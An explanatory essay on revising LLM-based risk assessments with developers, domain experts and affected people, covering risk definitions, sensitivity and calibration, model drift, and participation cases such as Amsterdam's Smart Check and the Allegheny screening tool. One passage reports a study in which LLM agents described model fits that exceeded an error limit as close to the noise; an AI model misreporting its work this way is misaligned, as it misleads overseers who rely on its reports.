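# Refining LLM-based risk assessment with developers, domain experts and affected people

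## What LLM-based risk models do and why they are revised

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. An LLM-based risk model is a procedure that uses an LLM to identify hazards, sort cases by risk, or estimate how likely or severe a harm is. These procedures need regular checking and correction because LLMs make errors and an assessment that was right last year may be wrong now. Several groups take part in that work. Developers build or change the system. Domain experts, such as clinicians or machinery safety engineers, have specialist knowledge of the harm being assessed. Affected people bear the consequences of the assessment, whether or not they use the system. The operator is the organisation that uses the system and acts on its output.

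### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete table of these triplets:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

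A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth.

Engineering students still learn this definition. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an online textbook, gives it as the more general alternative to "probability times damage", which yields an expected loss in, say, euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the multiplication because it hides differences that matter. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €10 million and a 1-in-10 chance of losing €100,000 both give an expected loss of €10,000, yet few people would prepare for them in the same way. They also conceded that no list of scenarios is ever complete, so they added a line for everything nobody has thought of, with its own probability. An LLM can add scenarios with little effort,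 but the list will still need that extra line.

A risk model breaks a danger such as "criminals use AI to break into company networks" into parts that people can estimate and dispute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits a cyberattack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. With made-up figures, 100 attackers making 5 attempts each, a 2% chance of overall success and $1 million of damage per success give an expected loss of $10 million a year. The breakdown shows which step holds attackers back, and so where a new AI capability would do the most harm. People can also compare the estimated risk with a fixed limit, such as the US aviation requirement that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion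 flight hours. A numerical prediction is also easier to check than a phrase like "significantly higher". If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show none, somebody can look for the faulty estimate.

Building a risk model has some benefit even before anyone writes down a number. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues note that the process brings out hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

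### Three jobs, and the evidence for checking them

LLMs do at least three jobs in risk assessment. They sort individual cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool at clinics in Nairobi that marks possible problems in a patient visit green, yellow or red. LLMs also draft hazard assessments of machines or computer systems. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues had an LLM draft one for autonomous forestry machinery. Finally, LLMs supply probabilities to quantitative models. Murray and colleagues tried this with simulated experts, meaning LLMs instructed to answer as specialists.

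The jobs differ most in their ground truth, the facts against which people can judge the output. For sorting, later events often provide some of it. The Nairobi clinics, for example, telephoned patients to ask whether they had recovered. But these outcomes are only partial evidence of whether care was correct, since many patients recover despite a mistake and some get worse after faultless care. To count clinical errors, Korom and colleagues relied on independent physicians who read the visit records. Sorting therefore tends to be judged by both later outcomes and expert verdicts, which may disagree.

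When a hazard assessment is drafted, expert judgement is usually the only check available. Gültekin and colleagues asked 12 safety and cybersecurity experts what they thought of theirs. A successful attack could later expose a gap in the assessment, but a year without one would prove very little, because there may have been no attempts.

Probabilities of rare events are even harder to check. An estimate of 2% is compatible with the observed outcome whether or not the event happens. Where events are frequent, records help, and insurers can compare their flood models with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that no such record exists for catastrophes that have never occurred, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Researchers can only check these models piece by piece. For example, they can measure in an experiment how much access to an LLM helps novice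 hackers with a set task, then compare the result with the model's figure for that step.

### An invented clinic network

A hypothetical clinic network, with invented figures, illustrates the standard measures. It has 10,000 patient visits a month, and 500 of them contain a serious error, such as a dangerous prescription. An LLM reads the notes of every visit and flags those that look risky. The first version of the system, version A, flags 1,200 visits, 400 of which contain a serious error.

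| Version A | Serious error | No serious error | All visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,700 | 8,800 |
| All visits | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly risky cases that the system flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. The other 100 are missed cases. The 800 flags on visits without a serious error are false alarms, so only 400 of the 1,200 flags, or one in three, are correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. Version A classifies 9,100 of the 10,000 visits correctly, or 91%, while a system that never flagged anything would reach 95% but miss all 500 risky cases.

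If the system also outputs probabilities, they should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. Of all visits given a 30% chance of containing a serious error, about 30 in 100 should contain one. If version A attached "70%" to each of its flags, it would be badly overconfident, since only 33% of them are right. Calibration is not enough by itself either, because a system that gave every visit a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated across the network but could not distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

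A real network would not have the numbers in the bottom half of this table without extra work. Staff see the flagged visits, but the missed cases are among 8,800 unflagged visits that nobody has a reason to reopen. One in 88 of these is a missed case, so clinicians would have to read about 880 records to find ten. A network that skips this review can count its false alarms but will know almost nothing about its model's sensitivity.

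### One turn of the cycle

Refinement starts with version A assessing a month of visits. Clinicians then review the flagged records and a sample of the unflagged ones, and write down where they disagree and why. They might find, for example, that version A missed several cases in which a child received an adult dose.

The next step is to find the cause, since the same error can have several possible causes. The notes may have left out the child's weight. The instructions to the LLM may not have mentioned dosing by weight, or the system may have supplied an outdated guideline. The LLM may have been given the right information and still produced a wrong answer. The reviewer may also be mistaken. Some faults are in the ordinary software around the LLM. In early testing at the Nairobi clinics, for example, dismissing one alert could trigger another, inappropriate one.

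What developers change depends on what they find. The cheapest correction is usually to the prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives with each case. The Nairobi prompt, for instance, contains local context, a summary of clinical guidelines, definitions and sample answers. If the LLM lacks a fact, developers can use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Gültekin and colleagues loaded 33 PDF files, among them an existing railway risk assessment, and could trace which passages the LLM had used. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. It costs more and is becoming less available. OpenAI has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop letting existing customers start new training jobs. Developers can also keep the LLM as it is and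 change the threshold, the level of concern at which the system raises a flag.

The group tests each revision before release because fixing one error can cause others. For example, a prompt that emphasizes children's doses might catch the missed cases but also produce hundreds of new alerts about harmless prescriptions. The group therefore runs the old and new versions on held-out cases, which nobody revising the system has seen, and compares the results with conditions it wrote down beforehand. If the new version meets them, the operator releases it for the stated purpose. Staff then keep sampling records and logging complaints and incidents, and the group uses their findings in the next review.

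### Why the cycle does not end

Risk models are revised because evidence changes. A model rests on many assumptions, such as how often attackers try something or how much skill a given step takes, and a single new attack campaign can overturn one of them. The workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues' paper did not settle how often to update a risk model, but they broadly agreed that updates should be triggered by new evidence and not by a fixed schedule alone. A fixed schedule is too slow when much is happening and wastes effort when nothing is. For the clinic network, the trigger might be a new treatment guideline.

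The conditions in which a system is used also change, even if nobody modifies the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the cases that come in, from concept drift, a change in the right answer to the same case. Data drift would occur if the clinic network opened a children's branch, and version A's 80% sensitivity, measured mostly on adults, might not hold there. Concept drift would occur if a new guideline made a prescription that was correct last year an error.

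The third cause is the supplier, and the operator may have no say in the change. Most operators rent an LLM from the company that runs it. The Nairobi tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model in the 2025 study. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut GPT-4o down for outside software on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and the new model and compare the outputs before they switch. This is sound advice, but three months is short if clinicians need to read records for the comparison.

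Users can see when a model is shut down, but suppliers also make less visible changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how they alter a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its safety policies and the infrastructure that runs it, while the access point stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had LLMs decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, suppliers had retired two a year later and withdrawn a third from the access route that the study used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size.

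This example shows that a model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. It covers only one surviving model on one task, so it gives no general rate of decay, and investment screening differs from clinical care. The invented network's 80% describes version A running on a particular model at a particular time. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids this problem but still has to deal with new evidence and new uses.

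### Where the idea comes from

Revising risk assessments in repeated rounds, with affected people taking part, predates LLMs. The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) is a standard statement of this approach. Federal agencies and two industry bodies had asked for help with "risk characterization", the stage at which analysts put their results into a form that decision makers can use. The Council's influential 1983 report, known as the Red Book, had treated this stage as the last step, a summary of finished science.

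The committee thought that view seriously deficient because an accurate summary is no use if the analysis answered the wrong question, as it explains in the opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ran test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the controversy grew. Some neighbours feared that so much money would go into building and testing the plant that the government could no longer refuse it, whatever the tests found, so better emission figures could not relieve their worry.

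The committee's alternative combines analysis, in which experts use systematic methods to answer factual questions, with deliberation, in which people discuss, reflect and try to persuade one another. The group deliberates to decide what is worth analysing, and the results raise new questions for it to discuss. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, a later chapter, illustrates this with a power company's search for a plant site. Company staff and an advisory group of community leaders proposed and weighted criteria for excluding sites, and the staff moved their weights towards the advisory group's after seeing them. Consultants then applied the criteria. Over successive rounds, the list fell from 172 areas to 61, 21 and 6, and finally to one preferred site with two alternates.

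A negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 more closely resembles the situation of an LLM's operator. The parties had to propose limits on disinfectant by-products but lacked data on the untreated water. They proposed a provisional limit, a second rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limit a few years later.

How well this works is uncertain. The committee admitted that many of its examples had never been carefully evaluated and that parts of the process had no clear definition of success. It also held that extensive participation is worth the expense only occasionally, and that routine decisions can follow a standard procedure if the choice of procedure is open to broad discussion. The hypothetical clinic network fits this pattern. No panel can debate 10,000 visits a month, but somebody has to decide what counts as a serious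 error and how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. The system then applies those decisions to every patient.

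## Choosing the participants and giving affected people influence

The invented clinic network has to decide whom to ask before it can decide how many false alarms to accept for each error it catches. Developers, clinicians and patients see different parts of the same mistake and will weigh it differently.

### What each group knows

Suppose version A misses a prescription that gives a child an adult dose. A pharmacist recognises the dose as dangerous. A developer can check whether the child's weight reached the LLM. A nurse knows why it didn't. The scales are in another room, and on busy days staff write weights on paper. The managers know whether the network can afford more scales. The child's mother knows that he was ill for three days and that nobody answered when she phoned.

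The table below generalises from this example. It includes front-line users, the staff who read the system's output and act on it.

| Group | Knows best | Poorly placed to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | What information the system receives and what a change would do to its output | What happens to a person after a flag, and how bad that is |
| Domain experts | Which errors are dangerous and what correct practice looks like | How the LLM will react to a new instruction |
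| Front-line users | What the records leave out and which alerts staff ignore | How many cases the system misses |
| Operator | Budget, staffing and legal duties | Whether its own savings justify a burden on others |
| Affected people | What an error costs them and what their record gets wrong | How common an error is across thousands of cases |

The right-hand column matters when someone writes the questions for a meeting. Patients can't estimate version A's sensitivity because each sees only a few visits. Nurses mostly deal with flagged visits, so they can't estimate it either, though they may feel that they can. Developers can calculate how many extra false alarms a lower threshold would cause for each missed case it prevents, but this gives them no special claim to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.

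### Selecting, paying and replacing members

Amsterdam has unusually detailed rules for a panel of affected people. Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare recipients in how they carry out the welfare laws, and Amsterdam long did so through its Participation Council. The city abolished the council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later the city set up a successor under new rules, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

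The new council has six to twelve members. The city aims to split the seats equally between individual recipients and organisations that represent them, with at most one seat per organisation, and to reflect the range of recipients' backgrounds and districts. This mix is sensible because organisations have seen many cases and are used to arguing with officials, while recipients know what this year's forms and letters are like.

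To limit conflicts of interest, the rules exclude elected councillors, members of the city executive and anyone the city employs or contracts to work on the welfare laws. An independent chair without a vote runs the meetings. But the city executive appoints the chair and all the members, and it chose the first group alone. For later vacancies, a committee nominates candidates, with half its seats for the council and half for people the executive picks. An operator that selects its own critics invites suspicion even if it chooses well, so the clinic network might let a patients' organisation fill some of the seats.

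Members receive an expense allowance, capped by Dutch wage-tax law. Low pay favours people who can afford to give their time away, while generous pay may make members hesitate to annoy the organisation that pays them. A fixed fee per meeting, agreed in advance and owed whatever the members advise, helps with both problems. Operators should also check that the fee won't reduce a participant's benefits.

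Members serve three-year terms and can renew once, after which they cannot return. The same rule excludes everyone who sat on the old Participation Council. The city set these limits to give other people a turn, but they also lose knowledge, because nobody who questioned the city's last welfare algorithm, described below, can join the body that would be asked about the next one. Staggered terms and a written list of past objections would preserve some of that knowledge.

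How participants are recruited affects what a panel tells the operator. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people who had experience of US child protection, mostly parents and caseworkers. They recruited many of them through personal contacts and an organisation for affected parents, which probably brought in more critics than a random sample would have. They excluded anyone under 18, and the group included only one former foster youth and one adoptee, so the children the system is supposed to protect were barely represented.

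To avoid imbalances of power, the researchers held two workshops for parents only, which leaders of the parents' organisation helped to run. Nobody had to describe painful experiences. The same precautions would suit the clinic network, since a patient who needs next month's prescription may not want to criticise a doctor in the same workshop.

### What participants need to see first

People can comment on a system's purpose without much technical knowledge. Stapleton and colleagues gave their participants ten minutes of background and two diagrams, one showing where agencies use predictive models and the other showing how developers build them. Only two participants had significant technical knowledge, but the groups still proposed concrete alternatives, such as a tool that evaluates the agency instead of the family, or one that alerts mandated reporters, such as teachers, when a report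 is unnecessary.

To comment on errors, people need figures they can picture. For version A, they could be told, "Each month we flag 1,200 visits. Of these, 800 contain no serious error. We also miss 100 visits that do contain one." They also need to know what happens after a flag, how well staff do without the system, and which decisions are still open, so that they don't spend time on questions the operator has already settled. Amsterdam's new rules require the city to inform its council adequately and in time, explain policy questions, and write up the advice as the members wish. Having the city write up the advice saves volunteers a lot of work, but members should check the wording if they are criticising the city.

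Non-technical staff at the developer's company need a description of the design while it is still easy to change. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, built a web tool for this handover after interviewing eight practitioners about where it goes wrong. One developer complained that "my PM [product manager] often overestimates what the model can achieve." In the tool, the developer fills in one block for each stage of the plan, from the problem and the data to testing and user feedback. A product manager or designer then reviews the blocks with a checklist, considering, for instance, whether the problem is ethical to solve and whether the measures of success are sufficient. In the full version, reviewers can also describe an affected person and have GPT-4 write what that person might worry about.

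Wu and colleagues tested it with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Developers drafted plans for systems adapted from real AI incidents, and their teammates had about 15 minutes per plan to look for possible harms. With the full tool, reviewers found 5.6 harms on average, compared with 1.9 using Google Docs and an existing harm worksheet. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool reviewers had used to find them. They rated those found with the full tool as somewhat more likely to occur but not significantly more severe.

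The difference is large, but the test was small and artificial. Teammates didn't know each other and never discussed the plans together. The two raters initially agreed only modestly, especially about severity. Nobody built the planned systems, so it is unclear how many of the extra harms were real. The tool seems useful for preparing a company's staff to talk to affected people, none of whom took part in the study.

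### Degrees of influence

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) remains the usual starting point for judging how much influence participants have. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials use the meetings to persuade or "cure" the public. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism: people may speak, but they cannot ensure that anyone acts on what they say. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give them a real share in decisions. Delgado and colleagues applied this line of thought to AI in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), reviewing published projects and interviewing 12 researchers and practitioners. Much of the participation they found was consultation on limited questions. Stapleton and colleagues' survey of the literature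 similarly found little work in machine learning that lets people decide whether to build a system in the first place.

Four degrees of influence are enough for an LLM-based risk model. The clinic network informs patients if it puts up a notice that an LLM reads their visit notes. It consults them if it asks for comments on a draft rule about when to telephone a patient after a flag. Patients shape the design if they and clinicians write the definition of a serious error together, and developers then build the system around it. They hold a vote or veto if the system cannot start without their consent (a later section examines this power). The power company in the National Research Council's example gave its community advisers the third degree of influence when its staff moved their own weights towards the advisers'. Amsterdam's new council has a strong form of consultation. It may advise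 without being asked, and the city must explicitly consider advice that arrives on time but can still decide against it.

A panel can have more influence over some questions than others. For example, patients might share the decision about what counts as a serious error but only be told about the wording of a prompt. The operator should tell the panel before the first meeting how much influence it will have over each question.

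People without a formal role can also stop a system. Stapleton and colleagues report that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm for assessing which children might get involved with the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

In more recent work in Amsterdam, Fontes and Jansen (2025) argue in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* that participation lets residents deliberate about values and trade-offs in city AI. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel* adds that a standing panel reaches fewer people than a broad survey but can study a hard subject in depth and follow a long project to its end.

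Critics reply that consultation can make a system look legitimate without changing it, because the operator can list the panel among its safeguards, next to the bias test and the privacy review, and carry on as planned. Defenders answer that participants without power over the system still notice errors that experts miss. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports parts of both arguments.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

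Smart Check was a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine, not an LLM, and people can trace the predictions of this kind of algorithm back to its inputs. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it with Amsterdam's cooperation. Their main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistical audit is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

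Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because recipients have to repay any benefits they were not entitled to.

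Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a long-time member, remembers that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" There were two more meetings. In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, and the city went ahead.

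The council's objection did not depend on the model's accuracy, which was still unknown because the city did not test the model until May 2022. That test showed bias against applicants without Dutch citizenship. The size of the bias depends on how fairness is defined, as Lighthouse's figures for this first model show.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
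| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is based on values, and developers have no special expertise in making it. They also can't avoid it by adjusting the model, because when the groups differ in how many applications need investigating, closing the gap on one measure tends to open a gap on another.

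The developers then reweighted the training data, giving non-Western applicants less weight among past cases that had deserved investigation and more weight among those that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, Lighthouse found that the model was already more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and that reweighting made this worse. The city had not checked how the model treated parents. A panel of recipients might well have suggested doing so, and asking them which groups to test takes almost no effort.

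In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at identifying those who deserved investigation. Lighthouse partly explains the extra flags by the training data. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low, which would have been easy to fix. The bias had also changed direction, which was harder to explain. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

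In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project team had wanted about another year to improve it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the project ended for good in autumn 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

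The critics of consultation have a good case here. The people most affected said no to the pilot, but the city ran it anyway. Even the elected city council heard about it only in the month it was due to begin. Open Research Amsterdam, a platform for the city's research, now lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input", but doesn't mention that the Participation Council asked the city to stop.

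The defenders have less evidence. The council did get some variables dropped, and its fear of discrimination proved justified, but no test has shown whether dropping them reduced errors. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported the project. If he is right, a veto would have ended it in 2022 and spared the applicants in the pilot. The city might then never have measured the bias of its own caseworkers, although van der Vliet says the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

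### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used its tool for screening reports of suspected child abuse or neglect since August 2016, and has revised it and had it evaluated several times. This tool is not an LLM either; Version 1 was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns weighted factors into a probability. Call screeners gather information about each report, and their supervisors decide whether to investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes how the tool supports that decision. Version 1 used more than 100 factors from public records, including jail bookings and mental health services, to give each child two scores from 1 to 20. The first predicted whether a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated. The second predicted whether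 someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. A high enough placement score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors could overrule it, and they investigated only 61% of those cases.

The county switched to version 2 at the end of 2018. By then, some data sources had changed and the county had learned from the first evaluations. In the new version, it dropped the second prediction. It also added birth records and removed records of public benefits, according to the methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

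The county held six meetings about the project. Three early meetings were for key outside stakeholders and funders. The other three were open to the community, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The county reports that this feedback influenced the project, but its account of the meetings doesn't describe any specific change. Its breakdown of the $1.2 million development cost lists four contractors and no payments to participants.

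Nearly three quarters of the call screeners surveyed sometimes saw a score that seemed wrong, and another 11% often did. They objected that the score took no account of a family that was already getting help and improving. The county corrected two faults involving missing or duplicate identity numbers in November 2016, and it added a function for reporting surprising scores. In the same survey, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicts. However, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which screeners had received minimal information about how the tool works and made a game of finding out. These findings can both be true, because screeners can understand what a score predicts without knowing how the tool produces it.

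Families appear much less often in this record. The consultants who evaluated the tool's introduction interviewed county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court, but the county's list of interviewees includes no parents or children. The workshops by Stapleton and colleagues are the nearest substitute, although most of their participants lived in New York or California, so their views concern such models in general. Most participants opposed the models and expected them to worsen existing problems in child protection. They considered whether anyone should use such a tool at all, whereas the county's open meetings were about a project already under way.

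*The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU paper by Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023), examined the values built into the tool. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the ACLU, summarises the analysis as finding that the county's design choices amounted to policy decisions and that the tool had no mechanism for amending past data. Families are especially well placed to raise the problem with past data, because a parent may be the only person who knows that an old record is wrong, and the system cannot use that knowledge without a way to correct the record. The ACLU made these criticisms even though it had been on the county's invitation list, so an invitation to a meeting should not be treated as evidence of agreement.

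Whether the tool made decisions fairer is still disputed. The county's summary of a Stanford University evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), compares children before and after the tool's introduction. The gap between Black and White children shrank by 92% in how often the county opened a case and by 32% in how often it investigated, though the second change was not statistically significant. These changes cannot all be attributed to the tool, because the county changed other policies in the same period and the pandemic began. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) reports another study of the tool, which found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overruling the score. The two findings are compatible, because staff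 with a tool may do better than either staff without one or the tool alone. If so, the system is acceptable partly because staff are free to disagree with the tool, and a revision that removed that freedom would need new testing.

### Can an LLM stand in for stakeholders?

Meetings with stakeholders take months, and some people decline to come back. LLMs answer in seconds, which makes them a tempting substitute. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to play the stakeholders for three AI systems: a medical diagnosis assistant, an autonomous vehicle and a fraud detector.

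First, GPT-4o listed nine stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, nurses and patients for the medical one. The researchers put each stakeholder into a one-line description of the system in use, then reworded the line in six ways that kept its meaning. An LLM-based tool from IBM read every version and picked the risks that applied from a fixed catalogue. To filter out answers that depended on wording, the researchers kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared for every version that had produced any risks at all. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of risks from those versions, the stakeholder's final set is what they have in common:

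*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

Another tool then explained each result with rules of the form "IF these reasons apply, DESPITE those". The researchers counted a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders differed on whether something was a risk. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for the fraud detector, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant. They left out one stakeholder in the fraud case because no wording produced any risks for that stakeholder.

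These rates are weak evidence of how much real people disagree. If "data bias" comes up in all six wordings for patients but only five of six for nurses, it counts as a risk for patients only. The study then records a conflict, although one change of wording may have caused it. One dissenter among eight or nine stakeholders is enough to produce a conflict. The simulated nurses and surgeons differ only by a few words in the prompt, and the study included no real nurses or surgeons for comparison. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations, and suggest adding feedback from real stakeholders in future work.

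Simulated viewpoints are still useful for suggesting questions. In the AI LEGO test, several reviewers said the invented personas helped them with unfamiliar subjects or when they had no colleague to consult. A wrong suggestion does little damage at that stage because someone can cross it out. Wu and colleagues call their personas a starting point, not a substitute for real stakeholders. A section below covers simulated technical experts, who supply probabilities and raise different problems.

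A simulation cannot consent on behalf of affected people, because they never authorised it to speak for them. It also has no experience to draw on, so it can suggest that a form might be confusing but cannot report that a particular clinic's form has no space for a child's weight. Nor can it hold anyone to account. When the Participation Council withdrew from Smart Check, officials had to proceed without its support, and journalists could later ask both sides why. A simulated objection does not put developers in that position, because they can reword the prompt and try again.

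The clinic network could therefore prepare for a meeting by asking an LLM to play a worried parent. It could then take the resulting questions to actual parents, who would remove the silly ones and add their own. The minutes should show which questions came from the LLM, so that nobody later mistakes them for patients' views.

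## Setting the standard for a good enough assessment

Suppose the clinic network's developers build version B, which flags fewer visits than version A. They run both on the same 10,000 visits, 500 of which contain a serious error.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 1,200 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 350 |
| False alarms | 800 | 350 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
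| Share of flags that are correct | 33% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 95% |

A patient who fears missed cases will favour version A. A manager who is tired of false alarms will favour version B, and can add that it is more accurate, although a system that never flagged anything would also reach 95%. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. They disagree about which errors are worse, and more testing won't settle that. The network needs an acceptance standard: written conditions, set before testing, that a version must meet to be used for a stated purpose. (A later section discusses who may set or waive it.)

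### Writing the standard before seeing results

If the group chooses its measure after seeing this table, each member can pick the row that suits them. If it never writes the measure down, nobody can check later why a version passed. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) examines a public-sector machine-learning project where this happened. The project's records contained 61 criteria, mostly technical metrics and checks that the software worked. Only one recorded a judgement by people who knew the subject, and none recorded an institutional condition, although political endorsement affected acceptance. Nobody had formalised any of the 17 criteria for success.

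A stated limit also changes how LLMs report on their own work. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), researchers had LLM agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, build simulations of physical systems. They then repeated the tasks on which the agents had most often delivered models with errors above a set limit. In nine runs with the original instructions, every model's error was again above the limit, and four reports described the fit as close to the noise in the data. When the instructions stated the limit, the agents compared their errors with it in 23 of 24 runs, and none described a fit worse than the limit as close to the noise. Some of those runs also included an instruction to make the comparison, so the limit alone may not explain the whole change.

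Developers sometimes set a standard before the formal test but base it on results they have already seen. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), developers set automatic release conditions for an LLM application. They knew from earlier runs that its citation coverage was 88–95%, and they set the pass mark below that. This is a sensible way to catch a sudden failure, which was their aim, but it can't show that the usual level is good enough. They also required a pass rate of at least 95% on safety tests and called this "near-zero tolerance", though it allows up to one test in twenty to fail.

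*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a stricter rule. The researchers registered in advance that they would rule out new types of problem above a certain rate only if no new type turned up ten or more times in their sample. With about 700,000 samples, that rate was roughly 3 in 100,000. They also listed the rule's assumptions, including that their search would find every type common enough to count.

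If a group discovers halfway through that one of its conditions was a mistake, as will sometimes happen, it should be free to change it, provided that it records the change and the reason and then tests on new cases. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who use LLMs to grade other systems' output, includes questions about whether they changed the criteria after tuning and whose values the criteria embed.

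### Adequate for what purpose?

Version A might be good enough for choosing which records a pharmacist rereads the next morning, but unacceptable for choosing which prescriptions may skip the pharmacist's usual check. Its sensitivity is 80% in both uses, but in the second, a missed case also goes without that check. Philosophers of science call this idea adequacy for purpose. They ask whether particular people, using a model in a particular way and setting, are likely to achieve a particular aim, rather than whether the model is accurate in general.

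The distinction is especially important for models that estimate total risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that low or only directional estimates may be enough to rank precautions, but that enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds. Many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

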